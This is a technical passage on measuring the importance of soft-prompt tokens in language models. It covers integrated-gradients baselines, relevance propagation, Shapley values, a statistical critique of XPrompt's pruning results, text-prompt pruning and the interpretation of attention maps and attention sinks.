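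For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents the least important input. This argument is weaker for soft tokens. Ma and colleagues started theirs from sampled vocabulary embeddings and trained them separately from the model, with only a slight pull towards zero, so a short soft token is not necessarily unimportant.

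A zero vector doesn't fully remove a token either. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the softmax in attention gives even a zero input a non-zero weight. The position still takes a share of the first layer's attention but adds nothing to the attention output, which leaves less weight for the real words.

The rescaling in T5 adds a numerical problem when the path starts at zero. A soft token at 1% strength gives other positions the same first-layer information as one at full strength, while a token at exactly zero gives them none. That whole effect therefore appears within a tiny stretch at the start of the path. With 50 evenly spaced points, the first falls at 2%, after that stretch, so the sum leaves the effect out. The completeness check would show that an amount is missing but not which tokens it belongs to. A path from a word embedding avoids this problem unless it passes close to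 zero.

The initial embedding is a useful baseline because it resembles vectors the model processed in training, and because the total then measures the gain from training the prompt. But a soft token that hardly moved gets a score near zero even if the model depends on it. For example, a soft token for the Winograd task might start as the embedding of *pronoun* and stay close to it because the word already worked, and this baseline would make it look useless. Using this baseline also requires having saved the starting vectors.

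The mean of tens of thousands of word embeddings is not the embedding of any actual word, and it may be unlike all of them. Another option is to use many random words as baselines and average the resulting scores. Under the completeness rule that *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives for this case, the averaged scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In a deep network, that average output generally differs from the output at the mean embedding, so the two methods generally produce scores with different totals.

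With any of these baselines, the frozen model has some preference between the two Winograd answers before the trained prompt is added. The scores add up only to the change from that starting preference. If a heatmap reports neither the baseline nor the model's output at the baseline, readers can't tell what the colours add up to.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output among its inputs without using a path. It starts from the output value and works backwards through the network, splitting the amount at each unit among the units that fed into it. These amounts are called relevances, and the splitting rules aim to keep their total the same from layer to layer. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the method to language models with separate rules for linear layers, attention and normalization. It gives each input token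 a signed score.

*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies AttnLRP to text prompts that ask a model to write optimization algorithms. It starts from the logit of each generated token and finds that the example code in the prompt and the strategy instruction attached to it had the strongest influence on the code the model wrote. The same procedure should work for soft tokens, because AttnLRP assigns relevance to the input embeddings, which is where soft tokens enter the model.

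In principle, relevances add up to the output, whereas integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at a baseline. In practice, the relevances may not add up exactly. Jantsch and colleagues take a softmax rule from Achtibat and colleagues and describe it as stable but "non-conservative", meaning that it does not keep the total constant.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the original form of relevance propagation. Two networks can compute the same output for every input and still receive different scores, because the splitting rules depend on how a network is built. Integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes. AttnLRP came after their counterexample and uses different rules, but these still follow the network's individual modules. Two researchers who agree on the soft prompt, the target and the example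 could therefore get different relevances from two equivalent versions of the same model.

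## Removing soft tokens: masking, pruning and retraining

The most direct way to find out what a soft token does is to run the model with and without it. The drop in the target when the token is removed is called its removal effect. To measure this effect, a researcher must first decide what counts as removing a learned vector.

### Zeroing, deleting, replacing and retraining

Ma and colleagues remove a soft token by setting its mask variable to 0, which leaves an empty position that still draws attention. In T5, the key and value at that position are also zeros, so every query matches it with a score of 0. (T5 also adds an offset that depends on distance, which this calculation ignores.) The softmax turns each score $s$ into $e^s$ and divides by the total. Since $e^0=1$, the empty position receives a weight of

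$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the other positions. If that sum is 40, ten zeroed tokens together take 10/50, or 20% of the attention. They give nothing back, so the information from the real tokens arrives at 80% of its former strength.

The empty position's query is also zero, so it matches all positions equally and takes a nearly even average of their values. From the second layer on, it therefore holds an ordinary non-zero vector that other positions can attend to.

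Zeroing some pieces of a token also enlarges the remaining coordinates, because of T5's rescaling. If a token's coordinates are all of similar size and only one of its 16 pieces survives, the coordinates in that piece are four times as large as before when they enter the first layer.

Deleting the position avoids the wasted attention but changes distances. If a researcher deletes the eighth of 20 soft tokens, the first seven move one place closer to the text. Keeping the position and blocking attention to it is cleaner. This is done by setting its attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the position gets no weight and the other tokens keep their distances. These operations can give different removal effects for the same token, and researchers sometimes mix them. Kim and colleagues, for example, define their score by zeroing a vector but then delete the low-scoring vectors.

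With a text prompt, a researcher can also put other words in the slot. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the whole vocabulary. For a prompt $p$ that produced the response $r$, their score for the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{\Pr(r\mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\,\Pr(r\mid p_{\mu\to v})}$$

Here $p_{\mu\to v}$ is the prompt with vocabulary item $v$ at position $\mu$, and $B(v)$ is the probability of finding $v$ there, given the rest of the prompt. The position stays, and only the information about which token occupied it disappears. Language models predict from left to right, so they don't give $B(v)$ directly. Shilpika and colleagues compute it with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of $v$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given $v$, then normalize.

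In the Mark and Pete sentence, for example, suppose that only three words fit the final slot: *truthful* with probability 0.5, *honest* with 0.2 and *skeptical* with 0.3. The model answers "Mark" with probability 0.9 after either of the first two words and 0.2 after *skeptical*. The denominator is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.69, and the score of *truthful* is $\log(0.9/0.69)\approx 0.27$. Now suppose the context lowers the probability of *skeptical* to 0.02 and raises the other two to make up the difference. The denominator rises to about 0.89 and the score falls to about 0.02. Replacing *truthful* with *skeptical* would still reverse the answer, but the score is almost zero because that replacement is so improbable.

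A negative score means the model would have assigned its own response a higher probability, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one prompt, Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score for *age*, the second half of *Passage*, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which favoured *entence* there. When they changed *Passage* to *Sentence*, the model's response became more coherent.

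They tested eight small models on seven prompts. One prompt is a Winograd-like sentence, about a water bottle that doesn't fit into a bag because "it" is too big, followed by a question about what "it" refers to. In the models they plotted, the labels *Sentence* and *Question* scored high. *Sentence* scored lower in GPT-Neo, which splits it into two tokens, than in the others. This is likely because each half of the word nearly determines the other, so removing one has little effect.

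This method has no direct counterpart for soft tokens. It needs a list of alternatives and a probability for each, but a language model assigns probabilities only to vocabulary items, and a soft token in T5-XL can be any point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Averaging over random word embeddings is possible, but the model provides no probabilities for them in a position that never held a word. Soft tokens from other training runs would be more realistic replacements. However, the third token of one run may not have the same function as the third token of another, so swapping them could break a working prompt even if each token is useful in its own prompt.

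Researchers can also retrain the prompt after removing a token to test whether the other tokens can learn to take over. They may often be able to, since Lester and colleagues found that the largest T5 did well with a single soft token. Removing a token can therefore have a large effect before retraining and almost none afterward.

### Redundancy and the Shapley value

As the two-token prompt showed, removal effects can miss duplicates. If a prompt has five duplicates and any one of them is enough, each has a removal effect of zero, so pruning every token with a zero effect deletes all five. Measuring again after each removal avoids this mistake, but the last duplicate is then scored as important only because the others were removed first.

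The Shapley value averages over all the possible orders instead. For a prompt of $m$ soft tokens, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all tokens and $f(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The bracket is the gain from adding token $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before it.

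Adding a third token to the two-token prompt shows how this works. Tokens 1 and 2 are still duplicates, and token 3 is something they both need:

$$f=4\cdot\min(1,\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\cdot\gamma_3$$

The margin is 4 if token 3 and at least one duplicate are present, and 0 otherwise. In each order, the token that completes a working prompt gets the whole gain.

| Order of adding | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
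|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

The removal effects are 0, 0 and 4. They correctly show that token 3 is indispensable, but they give the duplicates no credit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which are close but not equal to the Shapley values.

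Soft tokens can also interfere with each other. Suppose the margin is 0 with neither of two tokens, 2 with either one alone, and 1 with both. Removing either token from the pair raises the margin by 1, so each has a removal effect of −1 and looks harmful. Yet each is useful alone, and its Shapley value is $\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=0.5$. Once one token is removed, the removal effect of the other becomes +2. Calling either one a "negative token" would be misleading, because the harm comes from using them together.

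With 20 soft tokens, an exact calculation over the 104 development examples takes about 109 million forward passes. Sampling makes this manageable. A researcher adds the tokens one at a time in a random order, records each token's gain, and averages its gains over many orders. With 200 orders, this takes about 3,800 passes per example. If a token's gain varies between orders with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of its average is about 0.07 logits.

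Two methods for text prompts avoid the full calculation. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of token subsets by comparing the model's response to each reduced prompt with its original response. ContextCite removes random parts of a text and fits a sparse linear model that predicts the probability of the original response from the parts that remain. The weights of this linear model, called a surrogate, serve as the scores. Both methods would work for soft tokens once the researcher has chosen how to remove them.

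A linear surrogate can understate the importance of redundant tokens, though. In the earlier example of five duplicates with a total margin of 4, suppose each token is kept with probability one half. Each duplicate changes the margin only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in 16. Its weight in an ordinary linear fit is therefore 4/16 = 0.25, while its Shapley value is 4/5 = 0.8. The five weights add up to 1.25, less than a third of the margin.

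### The XPrompt pruning experiments

Ma and colleagues based their method on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. They first trained a prompt of 20 soft tokens (40,960 parameters) for T5-XL. They scored the tokens, pruned the low-scoring ones, and then pruned low-scoring pieces of the tokens that remained. They then reset the surviving pieces to their values from the end of the first training and trained them again with the original settings.

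In a preliminary experiment on the Winograd task, masking low-scoring tokens alone raised accuracy from 86.53% with the full prompt to 89.42%, while masking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 85.61%. Pruning and retraining then raised accuracy to 91.34% and left 6,144 parameters, or 15% of the original prompt. These parameters made up 48 of the prompt's 320 pieces, equivalent to three whole tokens.

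The XPrompt paper includes three controls. The reversed prompt contains only the parts that XPrompt pruned. The random prompt has tokens and pieces removed at random before retraining. The length-matched prompt has as many soft tokens as the pruned prompt and is trained with ordinary prompt tuning. The paper tests these controls on the Winograd task and two others from *SuperGLUE*: WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

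| Soft prompt (T5-XL) | WiC | Winograd | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tokens | 74.29 | 86.53 | 89.16 |
| Low-scoring tokens masked | 75.70 | 89.42 | 91.33 |
| Random tokens masked | 74.82 | 85.61 | 89.53 |
| XPrompt, pruned and retrained | 76.95 | 91.34 | 92.79 |
| Reversed | 73.02 | 85.57 | 89.16 |
| Random parts pruned, then retrained | 74.45 | 86.53 | 90.61 |
| Length-matched | 73.82 | 87.50 | 88.80 |

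XPrompt has the highest accuracy in every column, and masking low-scoring tokens gives higher accuracy than masking random ones on all three tasks. Both results support the importance score. The two kinds of masking leave the same number of empty positions, so attention wasted on those positions can't explain the difference between them.

Ma and colleagues also claim that the reversed prompt does significantly worse than all the other variants, but the results don't support this. On RTE it scores the same as the full prompt and higher than the length-matched one. On the Winograd task it gets one fewer answer right than the full prompt. They also describe the length-matched prompt as worse on average than the full prompt, but the averages over the three tasks are 83.37% and 83.33%.

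The paper attributes part of the gain to pruning both whole tokens and pieces of tokens. On the Winograd task, pruning only whole tokens gave 89.42% (93 of 104 correct), pruning only pieces gave 90.38% (94), and doing both gave 91.34% (95). Masking alone had also given 89.42%, so retraining seems to have added nothing on this task until the pieces were pruned as well.

### Whether the pruned tokens were harmful

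Ma and colleagues take these results as evidence of negative tokens. On the Winograd task, the model answered 90 of 104 examples correctly with the full prompt, 93 with low-scoring tokens masked, and 89 with random tokens masked. Masking low-scoring tokens therefore raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 3.3 points for an accuracy near 86.5% on 104 examples.

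That comparison is slightly unfair to the method because both prompts answered the same 104 questions, so only the questions on which they disagree matter. At best, masking corrected three wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. XPrompt's gain of five answers is stronger evidence, but even if it spoiled none, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in 16. For the same net gain, any spoiled answers would make the evidence weaker.

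The Winograd data may be too small to answer this question. If two prompts lead to different answers on a tenth of the sentences, reliably detecting a true gain of 3 points takes roughly 900 examples. The *SuperGLUE* version has 804 in total, most of them for training.

Ma and colleagues apply a different standard when the gap goes against their method. They write that XPrompt matches full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, on every task with T5-XL. On the Winograd task, XPrompt scored 91.34% and fine-tuning scored 95.20%, a gap of four answers. If a gap of four answers counts as a match, a gain of three answers is weak evidence for negative tokens.

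Other changes to the set-up move accuracy by similar amounts. An ordinary prompt of 10 tokens scored 82.69%, and one of 100 tokens scored 89.42%, the same as the masked prompt. XPrompt scored 88.61% when it started from random numbers rather than word embeddings. A few published Winograd figures, such as 70.39% and 91.94%, don't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 104. Some may be averages over several runs, or misprints.

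A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on the development set and reported accuracy on the same set, because access to the *SuperGLUE* test labels is restricted. They also searched nine pruning rates, from 10% to 90%, and the reported rate appears to be the one that did best on that set. They describe finding the best rate without trial training as an open problem.

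If nine pruned prompts were equally good and any two of them disagreed on ten of the 104 examples, the best of the nine would beat their average by about three correct answers through luck alone. The full prompt is tried only once, so it has no such advantage. The figure of ten is a guess, but the search could plausibly have inflated the pruned prompt's score by a few answers, and the whole gain is five.

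The best argument for XPrompt is that its gains are consistent. It beat ordinary prompt tuning on all seven tasks with all three sizes of T5, for a total of 21 comparisons. The average gain was 3.26 points for the smallest model, 2.96 for T5-XL and 1.88 for the largest. With only 32 training examples, it was ahead on all three tasks tried, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Winning all 21 comparisons would be almost impossible if pruning made no difference and nobody had searched for the best pruning rate.

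Searching over nine rates changes those odds. If the full prompt and the nine pruned prompts were equally good, the full prompt would come out on top only one time in ten. XPrompt would then win about 90% of comparisons without any real advantage, and it would win 21 in a row about 11% of the time. A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although this calculation treats the comparisons as independent and ignores ties.

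The gains on the larger datasets are harder to dismiss. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with 3,270 development examples, XPrompt gained 1.42 points with T5-XL, or about 46 answers, and 1.79 points with the largest T5. By the estimate above, picking the best of nine prompts would add about 0.6 points. Something in the procedure probably helps, but it's hard to say what, because the BoolQ results don't include the random, reversed and length-matched controls.

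One possible explanation for XPrompt's gain is its second round of training, which the full prompt doesn't get. The randomly pruned prompt also gets this second round, and it gained no correct answers on the Winograd task, one on WiC and four on RTE. XPrompt gained five, 17 and ten, so extra training probably isn't the whole explanation. But there appears to be only one random draw per task. Repeating the test with, say, 50 random masks and the same search over pruning rates would show how often random pruning produces a gain as large as XPrompt's. Training the full prompt for a second round would show how much the extra training helps without pruning.

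The reversed prompt is the best test of whether the pruned parts are harmful, and they do fairly well on it. On the Winograd task, it keeps the 85% of the numbers that XPrompt discards and gets 89 answers right instead of 90. Always answering "false" would get 66 right. On RTE, XPrompt keeps only 4 of 320 pieces, and the reversed prompt, which has the other 316, is as accurate as the full prompt. If the pruned parts were mainly harmful and only the surviving ones were useful, the reversed prompt should have done badly.

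Redundancy fits this pattern better. The high-scoring pieces are enough alone, and the rest of the prompt does almost as well without them. However, it is unclear from the description whether the reversed prompt was retrained, which could have restored its accuracy. There is also no reported accuracy for T5-XL without a soft prompt, so the frozen model may account for some of the performance.

Evidence from image models also suggests that low-scoring tokens are dispensable rather than harmful. Kim and colleagues pruned the learned vectors of an image model and measured accuracy on separate test data, averaged over three runs. Accuracy did not drop significantly when they kept the top-scoring 40–50% of vectors, even without retraining. It dropped considerably when they kept only 10–30%, but 20 epochs of retraining reversed the drop. If the low-scoring vectors had been doing harm, removing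 them should have raised accuracy before any retraining.

They also compared pruned prompts with prompts of the same length trained from scratch, using eight datasets selected because a short prompt does noticeably worse on them than a long one. Average accuracy was 58.8% with all the vectors. With half as many, training from scratch gave 58.4%, while pruning and retraining gave 59.7%. With a tenth, the figures were 52.7% and 55.5%. Training a long prompt and then cutting it down therefore seems to work better than training a short one. The gain over the full prompt may come from the additional epochs. The result is only suggestive for T5, because the vectors sit at every layer of an image model.

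Some of the pruned tokens could still have hurt accuracy on new sentences by fitting quirks of the training set. A prompt with 40,960 numbers can easily overfit when it is trained on only 554 examples, and pruning may reduce the overfitting.

### Pruning text prompts by direct search

Text prompts offer cleaner evidence that removing tokens can help. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, pruned prompts made of worked examples and often ended up with near-gibberish that performed better than the original. They selected prompts on one set of examples and reported accuracy on another, which avoids the selection problem in the XPrompt results.

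A well-known instruction for arithmetic problems tells the model to work step by step to be sure of having the right answer. With this instruction, InstructGPT scored 81.5% on a set of word problems. Wang and colleagues deleted five words, leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and accuracy rose to 86.7%.

Three search methods prune the prompt without relying on importance scores. The first tries deleting each token from left to right. It keeps a deletion if accuracy on 200 held-out examples improves, or falls only slightly below the best result so far. The second tries every possible deletion, makes the best one, and repeats until no deletion improves accuracy. The third, PromptQuine, is an evolutionary search that copies the prompt many times, deletes one to four random tokens from each copy, and makes further copies of the ones that do best.

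The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, starting from prompts with one worked example. LLMLingua and LLMLingua2 are existing tools for shortening prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 69.6% | 0% |
| LLMLingua | 68.1% | 30.0% |
| LLMLingua2 | 55.7% | 71.2% |
| Left-to-right deletion | 74.8% | 60.2% |
| Best single deletion each time | 75.3% | 8.7% |
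| PromptQuine | 77.5% | 52.9% |

Pruning may help soft prompts less than it helped these text prompts, because training has already adjusted every vector of a soft prompt to reduce the loss. The original text prompts were untrained, so they could easily contain words that lowered accuracy. The gains also depend on the wording around the examples. On SNLI, a task similar to RTE, the accuracy of pruned prompts ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% across three templates that differed only slightly.

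Wang and colleagues also considered attribution methods, which could be much faster than a search. They report that these methods generally failed to guide pruning towards better prompts, and that no method they tried gave reliable importance scores for this purpose.

Their search results suggest this is because whether a token can be safely deleted depends on which tokens have already been deleted. Always making the best single deletion is equivalent to recomputing every removal effect exactly at each step. Yet this method stopped after removing 8.7% of the tokens, when no further single deletion helped. It reached 77.3% accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while PromptQuine reached 86.5% by deleting several tokens at once and keeping a varied set of candidates. When Wang and colleagues deleted tokens in random order on the same task, the final prompts and their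 accuracies differed clearly between orders. Even perfectly measured removal effects for single tokens would therefore not have led to the best prompt.

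## Attention from and to soft tokens

An attention map is probably the easiest picture of a soft prompt to make, because a single forward pass produces the attention weights and a researcher only has to save them, whereas measuring removal effects takes many runs of the model. The map shows where each position draws its information from, but not how much a soft token changes the answer.

### Rows and columns of an attention map

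Let $s_{ij}$ be the raw score for the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ in one attention head. The attention weights are then:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

In an attention map, row $i$ contains the weights with which position $i$ attends to the others, and these weights sum to 1. Column $j$ contains the weights with which all positions attend to $j$, and their sum is not fixed.

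Every soft token has both a row and a column. To get an importance score, researchers usually average the column over positions, heads and layers. The result depends on which rows they include, as in this invented map:

| Attention from (rows) to (columns) | Soft token 1 | Soft token 2 | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft token 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Soft token 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
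| Word 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Word 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Averaged over all four rows, soft token 1 receives 0.275 of the attention and word 1 receives about 0.24. Averaged over the two word rows alone, soft token 1 receives 0.10 and word 1 receives 0.375. Most of the attention to soft token 1 comes from the soft prompt.

In a decoder-only model such as Llama, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A soft prompt placed first therefore cannot attend to the text that follows. If a map shows its tokens attending only to one another, that pattern results from this restriction rather than from training. Because the text can't influence the soft tokens, their keys and values at every layer are the same for every example.

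T5's encoder has no such restriction, so soft tokens and text tokens can attend to each other. As a result, the vector at a soft position differs from example to example from the second layer on. The decoder, which generates the answer, then attends to the encoder's final vectors, including those at the soft positions.

In decoder-only models, early positions also receive more attention because more positions can attend to them. Suppose a sequence has 100 positions and each attends equally to itself and every earlier position. The first position then receives a total weight of 5.2 and the fiftieth receives 0.7. A soft prompt at the start would therefore look important in a map of total attention received, even if no position gave it more weight than the other tokens it attends to.

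### The Capsule Prompt Tuning heatmap

In *All You Need is One*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) mapped attention in T5-Base (220 million parameters) with ten soft tokens, averaging over all heads and encoder layers on the RTE development examples. The text tokens attended strongly to the first position and to the template tokens *sentence*, *1* and the colon. The soft tokens attended mostly to one another and hardly at all to these template tokens.

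Liu and colleagues infer that soft prompts interact too little with the input, which limits how well the prompts can adapt to different examples. To remedy this, they averaged the vectors of the input text into one extra token and placed it before the soft prompt. Without further training, accuracy rose on RTE and on COPA, a task about causes and effects. In the new map, the extra token, which they call an "attention anchor", attended to the template tokens, and the text tokens attended to it. Adding two or more such tokens gradually lowered accuracy, eventually below that of the soft prompt alone.

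The map supports less than this inference because of how the soft prompt in it works. It is a deep prompt, with new learned vectors at each layer:

$$H^{i}=L_i(P^{i},H^{i-1})$$

Here $P^i$ is the soft prompt for layer $i$, and $H^i$ contains the vectors of the text after that layer. The model replaces its outputs at the soft positions with $P^{i+1}$. A soft token's attention row determines only the output at its own position, so in this design the soft tokens' rows have no effect on the answer. If all ten soft tokens had attended to *sentence*, the output would have been the same. Because these rows don't affect the loss, training did not optimize them either.

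Liu and colleagues mention that the tokens are discarded, but treat this as a reason why soft prompts fail to connect with the input. The columns are better evidence of weak interaction. In a second comparison, with a single learned vector per layer, the text tokens attended weakly to an ordinary deep prompt and strongly to a capsule prompt, which is a learned vector plus the average of the input. The capsule prompt was 6.73% better on CB, another *SuperGLUE* task. But unlike the ordinary prompt, it also gives the model a summary of the input, and its output carries over to the next layer. Either difference could explain the gain, so the comparison doesn't show that more attention caused it.

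Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that the colours show attention logits, the raw scores before the softmax, which explains why some are negative. Adding 5 to every logit in a row would change the colours but not the attention weights, so a darker row doesn't mean stronger attention.

Averaging logits over heads can rank two positions in the opposite order from averaging attention weights. Suppose a soft token has logits of 2, 2 and −6 in three heads, and a word has a logit of 0 in each. The soft token's average logit is −0.67, lower than the word's. But if these are the only two positions, the soft token gets 88% of the attention in two of the heads and almost none in the third, or 59% on average. The word would therefore be the darker cell in a map of average logits, but the lighter one in a map of average weights.

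### What a prefix can change in one layer

In a deep prompt, attention to a soft token (its column) matters more than attention from it (its row), but the column's weights still don't show what the other positions receive from the token. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) derived what a prefix can do to one attention layer in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

Take one head and one position in the text. Without a prefix, let the raw scores for the content (everything apart from the prefix) be $s_j$, so that content token $j$ has weight $a_j=e^{s_j}/Z_C$, where $Z_C=\sum_j e^{s_j}$. With value vectors $v_j$, the head's output is $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$. Now add prefix tokens with raw scores $r_p$ and value vectors $w_p$, and let $Z_P=\sum_p e^{r_p}$. The softmax now divides by $Z_P+Z_C$, so the prefix as a whole receives the weight

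$$\lambda=\frac{Z_P}{Z_P+Z_C}$$

and the weight of each content token becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_P+Z_C}=(1-\lambda)\,a_j$$

The prefix multiplies every content weight by the same factor. If the head gave two words weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the prefix takes 40% of the attention, the weights fall to 0.45 and 0.15. The first word still gets three times as much as the second. The head's new output is

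$$o'=(1-\lambda)\,o+\lambda u,\qquad u=\sum_p \frac{e^{r_p}}{Z_P}\,w_p$$

so the prefix shrinks the old output and adds a bias, $\lambda u$. With a one-token prefix, $u$ is that token's value vector, and the bias has the same direction for every input. With more tokens, $u$ is a weighted average of fixed value vectors, and the weights can vary with the query.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach it a task that requires a new attention pattern.

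The result holds exactly for a single head, as long as the content vectors entering the layer stay the same. In prompt tuning, this condition is met in the first layer, where the soft prompt has not yet affected the text. It also assumes that the model encodes positions by relative distance, as T5 does, because otherwise the added tokens shift the text to new positions. In the second layer, the bias from the first has changed the vectors that produce the queries and keys, so the relative pattern over the words can change. A map averaged over layers mixes the two situations.

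Averaging over heads can make attention appear to shift between words, even within one layer. Suppose head 1 gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and head 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 for each word. A soft prompt then takes none of the attention in head 1 and half of it in head 2, where the weights fall to 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are now 0.45 and 0.3. The ratio between the two words' weights is unchanged in each head, but the second word's average has fallen further because the soft prompt halved the weights in the head that favored it. On a heatmap of the averages, the soft prompt therefore seems to redirect attention to the first word.

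Subtracting the old output from the new one gives the size of the effect:

$$o'-o=\lambda\,(u-o)$$

The same formula applies to a single soft token, with $\lambda$ as its attention weight, $u$ as its value vector and $o$ as the output of the head without it. A token with half of the attention doesn't change the output if its value vector equals $o$, while a token with 5% of the attention moves the output by half a unit if its value vector is ten units from $o$. An attention map shows $\lambda$ but not $u-o$, so it contains only one of the two factors needed to calculate a token's effect even within one layer.

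Measurements on real models also show that a soft prompt can improve accuracy while receiving only a small share of attention. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts and prefixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to label abusive online comments. A prompt of 20 soft tokens received at most 25% of the attention in any layer, and 2% in the final one. A prefix of 500 vectors received 52% in the first layer and up to 94% in later ones. Blocking attention to either one returned accuracy to the level of the unadapted model, so both gains depended entirely on that attention.

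Aleksandrov and colleagues don't attribute the gap in attention to the method, because the soft prompt and the prefix also differed in length and random seed. They do suggest that a soft prompt acts by changing the vectors of the text, while a prefix keeps acting through attention at every layer. If so, the final layer of a prompt-tuned model can have a nearly blank column for each soft token because the information has already moved into those vectors.

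### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, such as the opening marker in Nguyen's experiment, are the opposite extreme. They exist because the weights in a row have to add up to 1. Even when a head has nothing relevant to attend to at a position, its attention has to go somewhere, and in trained language models it tends to go to one of the first few tokens. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) found that BERT's heads often give large weights to separator tokens whose value vectors are short, so little information comes through. In the formula above, this is a large $\lambda$ with $u$ close to zero, which mainly shrinks the rest of the output.

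Aleksandrov and colleagues traced how the attention sink arises in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Three of its many sub-networks, which they call super experts, write extremely large numbers into the vector of one early token, and later layers then send much of their attention to that token. Without a soft prompt, this happened at the chat template's role token in all 232 inputs they checked, regardless of topic. When they removed only the channel with the extreme value at the first three positions, the sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 on. A random change of the same size had a much smaller effect.

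Adding a soft prompt of 500 tokens moved the extreme value onto a soft token, and attention gathered on about twenty of the 500. This pattern may not reflect task knowledge, even though those twenty tokens would stand out in a heatmap as the most important part of the prompt. In a different test, an untrained prefix moved the sink to position 2 of the sequence, so vectors with no information about the task can change where a model puts its attention. The obvious control for a soft prompt would be to draw the same heatmap with the starting vectors and check which dark columns are already there.

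A prefix can also score well without a strong sink. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained two 500-vector prefixes for the same Qwen model with different learning rates, and both reached an $F_1$ of 0.807. ($F_1$ combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels the model finds.) One of them left no sink at all. Two more training runs with that prefix's learning rate but different random seeds kept the super experts active, so chance played a part. However, the prefix without a sink made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. With that prefix, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 275 on Wikipedia text, compared with 34 with the other prefix and 7 for the original model.

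Sinks may still matter to a model's performance. When Aleksandrov and colleagues disabled the super experts in the model with 500 soft tokens, its $F_1$ fell from 0.83 to 0.33, the score of a model that assigns no labels. Disabling experts may do more than remove the sink, but the result suggests that a soft token serving as a sink could be important when measured by the effect of removing it, even if it contains no task-specific information.

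Some models let attention heads leave part of their attention off the tokens. In gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, each head has a learned sink score that is included in the softmax but has no value vector. In gpt-oss-20b, this sink took between 13% and 70% of the attention, depending on the layer. Qwen has to place unused attention on an actual token, so its attention maps are hard to compare with those from gpt-oss.

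### Which tokens have to attend to the soft prompt

Blocking attention along selected routes gives more direct evidence of how a soft prompt influences an answer than an attention map does. Question tokens can attend to the soft prompt, which changes how the model represents the question, or response tokens can attend to it directly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, using a prompt of 256 soft tokens and a version of gpt-oss-20b.

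Zhang and colleagues had trained this soft prompt to make the model imitate a teacher, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning in mathematics. They measured the difference between the two models with the KL divergence, which is zero when their probabilities for every possible next token match. On 60 written solutions, each cut to its first 4,096 response tokens, the divergence from the teacher was 0.213 without the soft prompt and 0.032 with it. They measured how much of this 0.181 improvement remained when only some tokens could attend to the soft prompt.

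| Tokens that may attend to the soft prompt | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Response and question | 100% |
| Response only | 80% |
| Question only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

Most of the improvement came through the response tokens, mainly in the early layers that have full attention. The two partial figures add up to 113%, so the routes overlap and the figures aren't separate shares of a total. All the masks left the model's learned sinks in place, so heads could shift attention to the sinks when the soft prompt was masked.

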